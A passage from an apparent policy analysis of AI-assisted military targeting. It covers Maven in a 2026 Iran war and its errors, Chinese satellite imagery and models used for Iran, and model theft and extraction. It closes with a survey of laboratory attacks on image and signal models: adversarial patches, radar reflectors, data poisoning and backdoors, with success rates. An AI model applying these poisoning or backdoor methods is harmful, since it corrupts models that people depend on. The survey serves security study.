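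The launchers survived for at least two reasons. First, Iranian crews had been firing and then driving off, which made the launchers difficult to track, according to two sources quoted by the American broadcaster KQ2. Second, the Pentagon had few bombs that could reach deep bunkers and wanted to keep some for possible wars with North Korea and China, so it tried to seal many tunnel entrances instead of destroying what was inside. By May, US intelligence judged that Iran had regained access to roughly 90 percent of its underground missile facilities. The attackers had known where many of those tunnels were, so the survival of launchers inside them is weak evidence about how well the search worked.

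### What AI did in the Iran war

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. CSIS credits the system with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what was possible before it existed. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* cites a US Central Command figure that put the total above 13,000 by 9 April.

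These figures measure how fast the military processed targets. They don't separate moving launchers from buildings, or targets that a model discovered from those that planners had listed before the war. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) said it was unclear exactly how the US military was using Maven. The public record therefore supports the claim that AI helped the United States strike more places sooner, but it contains much less evidence about whether AI found launchers that analysts would have missed.

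Maven helped locate rocket launchers in Yemen, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a 2024 Bloomberg report. But KQ2's sources named Yemen's Houthi forces as an earlier case in which the United States struggled to track launchers. Both accounts can be true, because a system can find some launchers while the force as a whole survives.

### How often Maven is wrong

Most of the public error figures come from one journalist, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, whose book *Project Maven* draws on hundreds of interviews. Kraus (2026), reviewing the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, wonders whether insiders sometimes gave Manson a curated view. Outsiders can't check because the project has long been exempt from freedom-of-information requests. A second review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), reports more of her numbers. The comparison between about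 20 soldiers using Maven and a far larger targeting cell from the Iraq war comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which draws on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors who helped build the system.

| Setting | Result | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia, early use | More than half of detections wrong | Manson, reported by Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70 percent success | Manson, reported by *Point, click, destroy* |
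| Philippines | 30 percent success | Manson, reported by *Point, click, destroy* |
| Tests, reported in 2024 | About 60 percent of objects identified, against 84 percent for human analysts | Bloomberg, summarised in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* |
| Ukraine, long after deployment | Ten incorrect detections per square kilometre | Manson, reported by *Point, click, destroy* |
| Ukraine, busiest day | 267 possible targets passed on | Manson, reported by Kraus |

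The reviews don't define "success", which could mean the share of real objects that the models found or the share of alerts that were correct. The last row measures output and doesn't show how many of the targets were real. Newer versions may do better, as NGA claims.

In Somalia in 2017 the models labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan the next year they labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings. Performance dropped in the Philippines because people there walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine the models had trouble with snow and with tanks whose turrets had been blown off. The US Air Force found the same weakness when it tested its missile-recognition program on views from a new angle.

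Developers can fix such problems if someone notices them. Soldiers told Probasco that they had seen a model get worse as the weather changed and had worked with its developers to improve it. They could help because they could see what the model was getting wrong. An analyst looking for another country's hidden launchers usually doesn't know where they are, and so may not discover the model's mistakes until a missile is launched.

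Ten false detections per square kilometre would cripple a wide search, since the 1,260 square kilometres that a launcher could reach in half an hour would contain about 12,600 of them. Someone hunting only for launchers would have fewer to check, because Maven was looking for many kinds of object and they could ignore most of the detections. Cannaday and colleagues' model, which looked for a single kind of large, fixed site, produced about one false positive per 270 square kilometres.

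The models are sometimes better than people. An analyst once took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the area of a planned drone strike. The software detected him in less than a second when the Maven team ran the same video through it. But speed also makes checking harder. An NGA official told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, allowing the United States to find and hit 5,000 targets a day, or one every 17 seconds. Kraus quotes an officer who used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe approving the software's suggestions.

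### Right detections, wrong targets

Even a correct detection can lead to a bad strike, because detecting a vehicle does not show who is in it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men. The survivor, who lost an arm, said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

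An outdated database entry led to the worst known error of the Iran war. On the war's first day, American missiles hit an elementary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school was on land that had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, says that the main US targeting database still listed it as a military site. Satellite images had shown separate walls and a football pitch for years. Analysts had noted changes in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main database.

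Accounts differ on how much Maven was to blame for the school strike. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily on it and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame human reviewers working from old information. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting doesn't show that AI chose the school by itself. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it is unclear whether anyone carried out an optional check on the intelligence behind the target.

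An outdated label could do even more damage in a war between nuclear-armed states. The airfield at Krichev was a lumber mill until the summer of 2025, and a database not updated since then would still list it as one. If a state turned an ordinary army depot into a base for nuclear missiles, an enemy using an old database might bomb it in a conventional war without knowing the missiles were there.

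### Ukraine's attack on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, struck several Russian air bases with small drones that it had smuggled into Russia in lorries. The targets included Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. US officials estimated that about 20 were hit, of which around ten were destroyed.

The SBU said the drones combined human control with AI, which took over when some of them lost their signal. According to Ukrainian accounts, developers had trained the software on pictures of Soviet-built bombers in a museum at Poltava. That is plausible, because Ukraine inherited some of the same types of aircraft from the Soviet Union. But these claims come from the attacker, and nobody has independently counted how many hits depended on the software.

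If the account is true, AI helped the drones aim at aircraft whose location Ukraine already knew. The bombers stood in the open at well-known bases, where commercial satellites could photograph them. The museum also let the developers photograph real bombers from every side, an opportunity that people hunting for hidden launchers seldom have with their targets. An American team training a model to recognise China's DF-26 has to rely on parades and satellite pictures, or whatever spies can get.

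Russia did not respond to the attack with nuclear weapons, although its published doctrine lists attacks that undermine its nuclear forces as possible grounds for nuclear use. Bombers are the least important part of Russia's deterrent, and the attack did not damage its silos or submarines. The attack shows that a state can damage a rival's nuclear-capable aircraft without provoking nuclear retaliation, but a strike on mobile missiles or submarines might bring a very different response.

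### From Iran to Russia and China

American and Israeli aircraft could fly over much of Iran because its air defences were weak, so drones could watch a road for hours. An attacker searching Russia or China would have to rely mostly on satellites, which leave gaps in coverage, and on any spies it had. An analyst who doubted a satellite detection would often have to wait for the next pass to check it.

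Some searches don't require air superiority, though. Ukraine didn't have it, but the United States still sent it large numbers of possible Russian targets. Maven's developers had begun training models on satellite pictures in 2020, partly because an enemy is less likely to shoot down or jam a satellite than a drone. The search for Russian targets is the closest Maven is known to have come to searching for a nuclear-armed state's forces in wartime. But those targets were ordinary military equipment in a war zone, much of which had to move or fire to be useful, whereas a nuclear launcher can spend the whole war under a net in a forest thousands of kilometres from the front.

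Iran was also an easier target because it kept firing. Each launch gave away a launcher's position, which gave the attackers another chance to find it. A country trying to disarm a nuclear rival can't wait for launches, because the first one would mean that retaliation had begun. The attackers in Iran also had weeks to search, and even by the Israeli estimate, a quarter of the launchers still worked after a month. If a quarter of a rival's 100 nuclear launchers survived an attack, they could fire 25 missiles at the attacker's cities.

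Iran's survival rate is a poor guide to how many launchers would survive a nuclear attack, especially if they were still in garrisons or tunnels that the attacker had already located. A nuclear attacker wouldn't run short of bunker-busting bombs, and its warheads could collapse tunnels or wreck trucks without landing as close as conventional bombs must. Some of the launchers that Iran dug out and reused would not have survived a nuclear strike.

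The United States is also preparing for harder searches. Maven's developers tried to build a model for hunting submarines, but found that the hard drives on the navy's patrol aircraft were wiped after each mission. They eventually got the data and added hundreds of thousands of other inputs, from buoys to port cameras. A defence official told Manson that the United States watches China's armed forces "all the time" to collect training data. Training on this data could prevent a repeat of the Philippine failure, but only for what China lets others see in peacetime.

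North Korea resembles Iran more closely than Russia or China does, because it is a smaller country with a smaller missile force and makes heavy use of tunnels. An American president might conclude from the campaign against Iran that disarming North Korea is impossible, or that the campaign failed only because it used the wrong bombs. The second conclusion would be much more dangerous, because North Korea already has nuclear weapons and would need only a few surviving launchers to use them.

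## How rivals obtain the same capability

While American and Israeli forces were searching for Iran's launchers in 2026, Iran was studying American bases in pictures from Chinese satellites. Iran has few good satellites of its own and nothing like Project Maven, so its case shows how much intelligence a state can get without building either. A nuclear-armed state with modest satellites, such as North Korea or Pakistan, could in principle do the same.

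### Buying images

The cheapest way for a rival to get satellite intelligence is to use images that someone else has bought, labelled and published. MizarVision, founded in Hangzhou in 2021, owns no satellites. From February 2026 it published pictures of US forces gathering in the Middle East, with labels added by its AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026) reports that the posts covered the movements of the aircraft carriers Gerald R. Ford and Abraham Lincoln and the number and types of aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Verkkouutiset's *Kiinalaiset satelliittikuvat näyttävät USA:n asevoimien ryhmitystä lähes reaaliajassa*, a Finnish article, adds the coordinates of parked F-22 fighters and the positions of Patriot and THAAD missile defences. A security blog, Breached.company, repeats a press figure of about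 2,500 US military assets by 1 March, but doesn't explain what counts as an asset.

MizarVision doesn't disclose where its pictures come from. Some appear to be from the American company Vantor and Europe's Airbus, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, but Vantor said it sells nothing to Chinese entities. Chinese state media had reported that MizarVision used Planet's images. Planet said that MizarVision was not a client and that the pictures posted during the war were not from its satellites. Ryan Fedasiuk, who co-wrote the study of Chinese military purchases that Saalman used, understands that the firm buys many images from Jilin-1, a Chinese constellation of more than 100 satellites. Verkkouutiset names the European Space Agency and six private Chinese operators as sources. The agency's free images are too coarse to tell one fighter from another, so the sharp pictures must have come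 from elsewhere.

In April 2026 Australia's ABC News quoted a source in the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) as saying the Pentagon believed that Iran's Revolutionary Guards were using these pictures to help choose targets, and that MizarVision was acting maliciously. Khomenko, in *China’s AI Satellites Are Helping Iran Hunt US Bases, Intelligence Warns*, attributes the assessment to "officials", but ABC cites only one unnamed person. A second ABC News story cites analysts who thought the pictures could help Iran target forces to within a third of a square metre. A square of that area is about 58 centimetres wide, roughly one pixel of a sharp commercial image. The figure therefore describes how precisely a picture can locate an object, and a missile may still land much further away.

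Other Americans were less worried. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that adversaries were passing on information they shouldn't, and that "ultimately we move things around". Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Chinese intelligence was under pressure after the US operation to capture Venezuela's president surprised Beijing, and that boasts by private firms were one way to respond. MizarVision claims to have tracked the American build-up for that operation months ahead. It could have done so and Beijing could still have been surprised, because pictures of ships don't show what a president will order them to do. A second Hangzhou firm, Jing'an, posted what it called a recording of two B-2 bombers talking to each other, then deleted it. US officials doubted the claim, which would matter if true because the B-2 can carry nuclear weapons.

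VietNamNet's *Vệ tinh AI Trung Quốc giúp Iran săn lùng căn cứ Mỹ* reports that China's foreign ministry said Chinese companies must follow the law and called the use of open-source images normal market practice. The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese sources gave satelite imagery to Iran for strikes on US bases* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Iran obtained images from Chinese sources before a strike that killed three US servicemen. SatNews' *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026) names Russia as another supplier. Western companies withheld images of the region during the war, but a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima quotes the view that the public lost access to images while Iran did not.

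### Buying a satellite

A state that orders satellite images reveals to the seller what it wants to see, and the seller can refuse. Owning a satellite gives the state more control. In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had secretly bought a Chinese satellite, TEE-01B, in late 2024. The article, *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases* (Johnson, Andringa and colleagues, 2026), relied on leaked Iranian military documents, time-stamped lists of coordinates and an analysis of the satellite's orbit. The Maritime Executive judged in *Iran Using Chinese Satellite to Target US and GCC Countries* (2026) that the report was the newspaper's own investigation, not a leak from an intelligence agency seeking influence.

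The satellite launched from a Chinese military site on 6 June 2024. According to the research firm Kharon, a Beijing broker, Earth Eye, commissioned it and Chang Guang Satellite Technology, which operates Jilin-1, built it, though the Financial Times named Earth Eye as the builder. Earth Eye sells satellites by "in-orbit delivery", meaning the customer takes over once the satellite is in space. VietNamNet's *Vệ tinh TEE-01B Trung Quốc* puts the price at about $36.6 million, including software and long-term support.

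*FT*, CursDeGuvernare's Romanian summary of the investigation, reports that the satellite photographed Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia on 13, 14 and 15 March 2026. On 14 March President Trump confirmed that Iran had hit American aircraft there. The attack damaged five refuelling tankers. The satellite also photographed a base in Jordan, the area around the US Fifth Fleet's base in Bahrain and the airport at Erbil in Iraq, about when the Guards claimed attacks there.

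TEE-01B's pixels are about half a metre across, while those of Iran's best military satellite are about five metres. A 40-metre tanker is 80 pixels long in a TEE-01B picture but only eight in one from the Iranian satellite, too few to show much damage. However, TEE-01B photographs a strip just 14.8 kilometres wide and passes over a given place once or twice a day, and usually only one pass is suitable for a good picture. That is enough to photograph aircraft parked at a known base, but not to track a missile truck, which could cross the strip in 22 minutes at 40 kilometres an hour.

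The deal also gave Iran the use of ground stations run by Emposat, a Beijing company with sites in Asia and Latin America. According to China in Space's *Iran Allegedly Using Chinese Satellite Images, Surprising U.S. Space Force*, the United States attacked Iran's own satellites and their supporting facilities and declared "space superiority" two weeks into the war, but Iran kept getting information from space. Emposat denied knowing that Iran was using its stations, according to a report cited by the French institute Ifri (2026). China's foreign ministry said the reports linking Chinese commercial satellites to Iranian strikes were untrue, according to Business Today.

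This arrangement makes sabotage more dangerous. To cut such a satellite's ground link, the United States would have to attack a Chinese company's equipment, possibly in a third country. That would risk a dispute with China, a nuclear-armed state that wasn't involved in the fighting.

Nuclear-armed states also seem to find such purchases useful. Kharon notes that a satellite built by another Chinese company, MinoSpace, reportedly came under Russian ownership after its launch in 2024 and was later used to monitor Ukraine. The European Union has sanctioned Chang Guang over the sale of two satellites to the Russian mercenary group Wagner, according to Clubic's *Seize puces NVIDIA ont entraîné l'IA d'un satellite acheté par l'Iran*.

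### Training a model on commercial images

Chang Guang has also built AI to interpret its satellite images. *CGEarthEye* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of five vision models trained on Jilin-1 images whose pixels are each 75 centimetres across on the ground. The images show about two million places in China, each photographed once a quarter in 2023, and about eight million places elsewhere, each photographed once.

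Nobody had to label these images. For each one, the software makes up to 15 variants by cropping it, changing its colours, flipping it, blanking out patches or, for places in China, substituting a picture from another season. Two copies of the model, called the teacher and the student, convert the variants into lists of numbers. The teacher gets two large crops and the student gets everything else, and training adjusts the student until its numbers match the teacher's. The software then updates the teacher by averaging the two copies' parameters, with a weight of 99.2 percent on the teacher's and 0.8 percent on the student's. To match the teacher, the student has to learn what stays the same about a place when the light, framing or season changes. Developers can then train the model for a particular task with far fewer labelled pictures, which could save a lot of money.

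Training CGEarthEye took 150 days on 16 Nvidia A800 chips, or 57,600 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $115,000. SkySense, an earlier model of the same kind, used more than 80 servers with eight chips each, at least 40 times as many chips. On a standard test of finding 20 kinds of object, CGEarthEye scored 0.826 out of 1 and SkySense scored 0.787, though SkySense did slightly better on some other tests.

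Yi and colleagues also tested the model on a district of Shenzhen that had 253 tower cranes. After training on 24,887 labelled images, it found about 209 of them and raised about 12 false alarms. It did worse at spotting buildings that had been built or demolished. The paper reports that it found 65 percent of 979 changes, but the rate calculated from the paper's other figures is about 51 percent, unless one detection could cover several changes. Some other results also differ between the text and the tables, so the numbers are approximate.

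The model needs little hardware once it is trained. A small version can search about 23,000 square kilometres an hour on one gaming graphics card. In about four hours, it could cover the area that Cannaday and colleagues searched for missile sites.

The paper reports no tests on military targets, and a crane is much easier to find than a launcher under a net. But in a stock-exchange document quoted by Clubic, the company calls the technology essential to building a worldwide database of important military targets.

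No one has shown a link between CGEarthEye and Iran's strikes. The American broadcaster CNBC, which reported on the chips, said it was unclear whether the model had processed the pictures taken before and after the attacks. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* points out that CNBC didn't show that the satellite used any AI, and that selling a satellite doesn't mean supplying the model. RBC-Ukraine's *Китайський супутник на чипах Nvidia допомагав Ірану стежити за військовими базами США* nevertheless says the model played a key role in recognising military equipment in the pictures, though Iranian officers could have found five large aircraft at a famous air base by eye.

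### Downloading, stealing or imitating a model

A rival may not have to train a model from scratch. Yi and colleagues promised to publish CGEarthEye's code and weights (the values set during training), which would let any government download and run it. They also compared it with DINOv2, an open model from the American company Meta that was trained on ordinary photographs. DINOv2 scored 0.802 on the object-finding test, against CGEarthEye's 0.826, and trailed by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points on three other tests. A free model not specialised in satellite pictures was therefore nearly as good, provided someone supplied labelled examples for the final step.

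Reuters has reported that Chinese researchers built a language model for military use on top of Llama, an open model from Meta. Open language models still trail the best closed ones on general tests, but that gap may matter little for intelligence tasks that don't need the best model, such as translating a speech or searching documents for a place name. A group may also use a closed model as a customer. Tom's Hardware mentions in passing that Yemen's Houthis used Anthropic's Claude to target US warships, but gives no details.

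A rival can steal a model by copying a file. The largest version of CGEarthEye has 1.1 billion parameters, so at two bytes each it would fit on a cheap memory stick, taking up 2.2 gigabytes. In the best-known leak, Meta shared the first version of Llama with approved researchers in February 2023, and within weeks someone had posted it publicly online. A military model on a classified network would be much harder to steal, and a thief would probably need an insider or an implant.

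A rival can also imitate a model without obtaining the file. It sends the model many inputs, collects the answers and trains its own model to give the same ones. Researchers have demonstrated this method in the laboratory, and in January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used the outputs of OpenAI's models in this way. The method only works if the imitator can see the answers, and outsiders can't see those of a secret military model. MizarVision, however, posts its answers in public. Anyone who collects its labelled pictures of Patriot batteries has the beginnings of a training set, including any mistakes in the labels.

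### What export controls and sanctions can stop

Nvidia introduced the A800 in 2022 to keep selling to China under American export limits. The chip is based on the A100 but exchanges data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. Nvidia could legally sell it to commercial but not military customers in China for part of 2022 and 2023, until the United States banned all exports of it to China in 2023. Clubic reports that nobody knows when Chang Guang got its 16 chips. The training images cover all four quarters of 2023, so the training probably began in 2024, after the ban, which did not affect chips already in China.

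Nvidia says its sales followed the rules. But US lawmakers say its chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under questioning that some of its chips had reached China illegally, RBC-Ukraine reports.

Export controls should work best against projects that need tens of thousands of new chips, because smugglers and old stock can't easily supply that many. The controls may therefore slow work on China's largest language models, but they can do little about an image model that needs 16 older chips to train and a gaming graphics card to run. As Business Today points out, the finished software can also go to other countries without any chips crossing a border.

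The US sanctions of 8 May 2026 targeted imagery. The U.S. Department of State's *Fact Sheet* (2026) names three Chinese companies and an Iranian arms exporter, and does not mention AI or chips. It accuses Earth Eye of providing images to Iran and Chang Guang of photographing American and allied bases to meet Iranian requests. The third Chinese company, MizarVision, was sanctioned for publishing open-source images of US military activity.

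Chang Guang had already been under US sanctions since December 2023, which evidently did not stop it. Kharon found that the company's planned stock-market listing was still on track after the new sanctions, with about $70 million from state-linked investors. According to China in Space's *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties*, the measures were unlikely to have any real effect. Zhang (2026), in *Chinese satellite company releases images of Nvidia, Apple HQs*, reports that in June the company released sharp pictures of Nvidia's and Apple's headquarters, which it called "routine satellite news".

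### What is hard to copy

Everything Iran is known to have photographed with TEE-01B was either a fixed site or parked at one. Finding hidden nuclear forces takes much more than a high-resolution camera and a trained model.

One obstacle is a shortage of labelled data. CGEarthEye needed almost 25,000 labelled images to find cranes, which stand in the open in every large Chinese city. No rival is likely to have 25,000 pictures of American submarines at sea or Russian missile trucks under nets. The United States has more such material than most countries, but keeps it secret.

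Rivals can also buy sensors. China has plenty to sell, since only the United States has more Earth-observation satellites, according to The Wire China (2026). But a customer with one optical satellite gets one good image of a site a day, in clear weather, while tracking a mobile missile launcher takes hundreds of radar satellites. A nuclear-armed seller would be very unlikely to offer a foreign government that much coverage of the seller's own territory.

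Korda (2026) writes that it can also take analysts years to learn where and what to look for, and that the images can be too expensive for individual researchers. *Eyes in the Sky* describes how researchers without access to secrets discovered 320 new Chinese missile silos in 2021. Korda's colleague Hans Kristensen used a Chinese television video of a military exercise to find a missile training area, where inflatable domes covered new silos. Within a month, Korda and others had found three more silo fields by looking for the same domes. A few people were able to do this with commercial satellite images, but someone first had to recognise that the domes mattered.

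An intelligence service must then change how it works, and money doesn't guarantee that. The DIA Office of the Inspector General's *Artificial Intelligence Capabilities for Intelligence Collection and Analysis* (2025) examined barriers to the agency's adoption of AI and made ten recommendations. A smaller and more centralised service might adopt AI faster than the DIA, but it would have fewer people who could tell their superiors that the software was wrong.

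### A copy without the checks

The United States has already lost most of its advantage in watching large objects at known bases, including nuclear-capable bombers and missile garrisons. It probably keeps a long lead in searching for things that move or hide, because that depends on sensors and secret data.

A state with a stolen copy of its enemy's model could also reduce this lead by changing the nets over its launchers until the model stopped detecting the trucks underneath. It would need only its own launchers and a drone to photograph them from above, not satellites. The model's owner might notice only that it was finding fewer launchers.

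Copying a model can also harm the state that copies it. That state may have the file, but it lacks the records of where the model fails, the people who know its quirks and the second sensor that the owner uses to check its output. CGEarthEye was trained on only one image of each foreign location, which can't show how the place changes with the seasons, so a foreign user might find that the model works less well in snow. A state that expects theft could also leave a doctored model for thieves to take.

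Suppose a small nuclear power uses a copied model and one satellite to watch 20 of its rival's missile garrisons. It gets one picture of each garrison a day, and in 1 percent of the pictures the model wrongly classifies the launchers as gone. That is 73 false alarms a year, or about one every five days. A state with many satellites could check each alarm within an hour or so and compare it with radio intercepts. The small power has to wait until the next day for another picture, or longer if it is cloudy. In a crisis, its leaders may feel unable to wait that long before sending out their own launchers.

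## Laboratory attacks on AI image analysis and language models

The false alarms in that example are accidents, but a rival can also cause a model's errors on purpose. Researchers have done this in laboratories for more than a decade, often reporting success rates above 90 percent. But many of them had complete knowledge of the target model, and few of the tests involved a real object photographed from the air.

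### What each attack needs

*The emerging AI battlespace* (Jingjie He, 2026) divides attacks on satellite image analysis into data poisoning, model evasion, data inference and model extraction. Backdoors are usually a form of poisoning.

| Attack | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Tampers with training data so that the finished model makes errors | A way to get pictures, labels or text into the training data |
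| Backdoor | Trains the model to misbehave only when a trigger is present | The same, or access to the training process or the model file, and later a way to present the trigger |
| Evasion | Alters an object or image so that a finished model misclassifies it | Control of the object or the image, and preferably a copy of the model |
| Data inference | Works out which pictures or facts the training data contained | The model's answers, or the model itself |
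| Model extraction | Trains an imitation on the model's answers | Many inputs and the answers to them |

Evasion is the easiest attack to attempt, because a state can paint or cover its own launchers. Changing the pixels after the satellite has taken the picture is harder, because the attacker has to break into the pipeline that handles the images.

Data inference works because a model tends to give higher confidence scores to pictures it was trained on. A spy who could compare these scores across many pictures might learn which garrisons the model's owner had already photographed and labelled. Jingjie He gives no success rates for inference or extraction, and both are difficult against a secret military model.

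### Hiding a car from a camera

To hide an object from a detection model, researchers use a program to adjust a printed pattern, called an adversarial patch, until the model's confidence score for the object falls.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, were among the first to test such attacks outdoors from above. They trained a common detector, YOLOv3, to find cars in overhead pictures. They put printed patches on the roofs of three cars, or on the ground around them, and filmed the cars from a tenth-floor balcony 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres. The detector's score for one car fell from 0.914 without a patch to 0.288 with strips of patterned paper around it, below the detection threshold of 0.5. Across 11 combinations of car, patch, light and movement, the average score fell by 25 to 80 percent.

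The patches worked less well when filmed from higher up. In sunlight, a white car with a patch on its roof kept 29 percent of its normal score from 40 metres and 75 percent from 60 metres. A grey car kept 25 percent and 51 percent at the same heights. At 75 percent, a car that normally scores 0.9 would still score about 0.67, so the detector would report it. Height may not be the only reason for the difference, because the two sites differed and each had its own patch. Shade and movement had less effect. Patches on the ground worked better than roof patches in computer tests but worse outdoors, which is a good reason to distrust results from computer tests alone.

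Most of the newer evidence comes from such tests. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) pasted adversarial patches into aerial pictures. The detector's average precision, a score that falls when it misses cars or reports false ones, dropped from 56 percent to between 6 and 11 percent. But a random pattern on the roof cut it to 20 percent, so most of the drop came from covering the roof with any pattern. The design mattered more for the confidence score, which fell by 73 percent with the designed roof patch and 29 percent with the random one.

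Simulated rain, snow, fog and changes of light reduced precision from 56 to 34 percent without a patch, and to between 7 and 14 percent with one. Patches designed using bad-weather pictures were slightly more effective in every comparison of average precision. Woo and Lee conclude that using such pictures doesn't help, but that is true only of the confidence scores. Their outdoor results are figures that Du and colleagues had already published, so they aren't a second field test.

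This kind of attack is much harder against satellite images than drone images. The roof patch measured about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, so it would cover roughly four pixels in an image with half-metre pixels, and almost none of the pattern would be visible. A missile launcher 20 metres long and three metres wide would cover about 240 pixels, enough for a coarse pattern, but none of these tests included that case.

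It's also unclear how well a patch made for one model works on another. In *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (2023), Lian, Wang and colleagues placed patterns around the target and reported that they transferred well between aerial detectors. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which patterns made for one family of detectors worked poorly against another. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) proposed a way to hide aircraft and noted that several earlier teams had never tested their patches in the physical world.

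### Confusing a radar

Radar doesn't detect printed colours, so researchers use corner reflectors, which are metal plates joined at right angles that send a pulse back the way it came. Each one appears as a bright spot in a SAR image. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated placing them on and around military vehicles from a well-known American set of radar images. The main model they targeted normally identified 99.6 percent of the vehicles correctly.

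With four reflectors, each 30 centimetres across, the model got 69 percent of its previously correct answers wrong, averaged over all viewing directions. Four reflectors in random positions fooled it only 7 percent of the time, so the high error rate was due to the reflectors' careful placement, not just their presence. Three well-placed reflectors fooled it 41 percent of the time, and eight fooled it 82 percent. If the attacker knew the exact viewing angle, a single reflector could succeed up to 99 percent of the time, but this fell to 47 percent if the attacker's estimate of the angle could be off by as much as 45 degrees.

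A state can calculate when a known satellite will pass and from which direction, so it might come close to the better figure against a rival with one or two radar satellites. Against a rival with dozens, the result for unknown angles is more relevant.

A successful attack of this kind changes a vehicle's label but doesn't hide the vehicle. Lemeire and colleagues count any wrong label as a success, so a launcher mislabelled as a howitzer would still be reported as a military vehicle. An analyst might also notice the bright spots, though people find radar images hard to read. The simulation placed the radar about five kilometres away, a distance typical of an aircraft rather than a satellite. It also left out echoes that bounce between vehicle and reflector, and cases where the vehicle blocks the radar's view of a reflector. Lemeire and colleagues say that nobody has yet demonstrated an attack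 of this kind on a real SAR system.

### Backdoors in image models

The simplest way to poison a model is to change the labels on its training pictures, but this makes the model worse at its ordinary work, so its owner may notice. A backdoor is harder to detect. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared the two methods on small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. Changing labels noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures, while backdoors reduced it by at most 3.3 percentage points and succeeded on 97 to 100 percent of pictures containing the trigger.

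Backdoor attacks also work on models that analyze satellite images, which are more complicated than handwritten digits. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) credits Brewer and colleagues with the first such experiments, which targeted models that classified land use and road quality. In *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022) made the trigger hard to see by mixing a faint second picture into the broad light and dark areas of each training image, leaving the fine detail alone. They also changed the image's label. The better of their two triggers succeeded 88 to 98 percent of the time across four models and two sets of images, and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most 3.4 points.

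However, the researchers altered 30 percent of the training images, or 1,500 of the 5,000 in the larger set. Few attackers could do that unnoticed. The faint trigger also covers the whole picture, so an attacker would need access to the pictures again to use it. A mark on a roof would avoid that problem, and its nearest equivalent in the study was an older method that stamps a small mark on the image. That method succeeded 92 to 98 percent of the time with the larger set but only 42 to 71 percent with the smaller one.

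Other work needed far less poisoned data. *CIS-BA* (2025) used an ordinary scene as the trigger, a person holding an umbrella overhead, and the attack's success levelled off once more than 0.9 percent of the training pictures were poisoned. Those pictures were not satellite or aerial images. If the same share were enough for a set the size of the crane pictures used with CGEarthEye, an attacker would have to alter about 224 pictures. Such percentages are hard to compare between papers because they are not always calculated the same way. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) divides the number of poisoned pictures by the number of clean ones instead of by the total, which would turn Dräger and colleagues' 30 percent into 43 percent.

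According to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), attackers can use a backdoor in an object detector to make objects vanish, mislabel them or insert objects that aren't there, and one attack does all three across an entire scene. For a model watching missile garrisons, inserted objects may be the most dangerous, because hiding a launcher helps it survive, while a dozen invented launchers on a road could look like preparations for war.

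Models that classify radio signals are vulnerable too. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) attacked a model that recognises how a transmitter encodes its signal, which can help identify the transmitter. In simulation, the attack succeeded about 95 percent of the time after poisoning 5 percent of the training data, and its success rate stayed above 92 percent over a wide range of background noise. Two older attacks had to poison 12 and 15 percent of the data to do as well.

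According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), attackers can insert backdoors through outsourced data, outsourced training or ready-made models that a user then adapts. *DeBackdoor* (2025) adds that an attacker can change the model's parameters directly, without tampering with the data. Under NGA's labelling plans, many people will handle its training images, though presumably most of them will have security clearances. A smaller power that adapts a free model must instead trust whoever made the model file.

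### 250 documents

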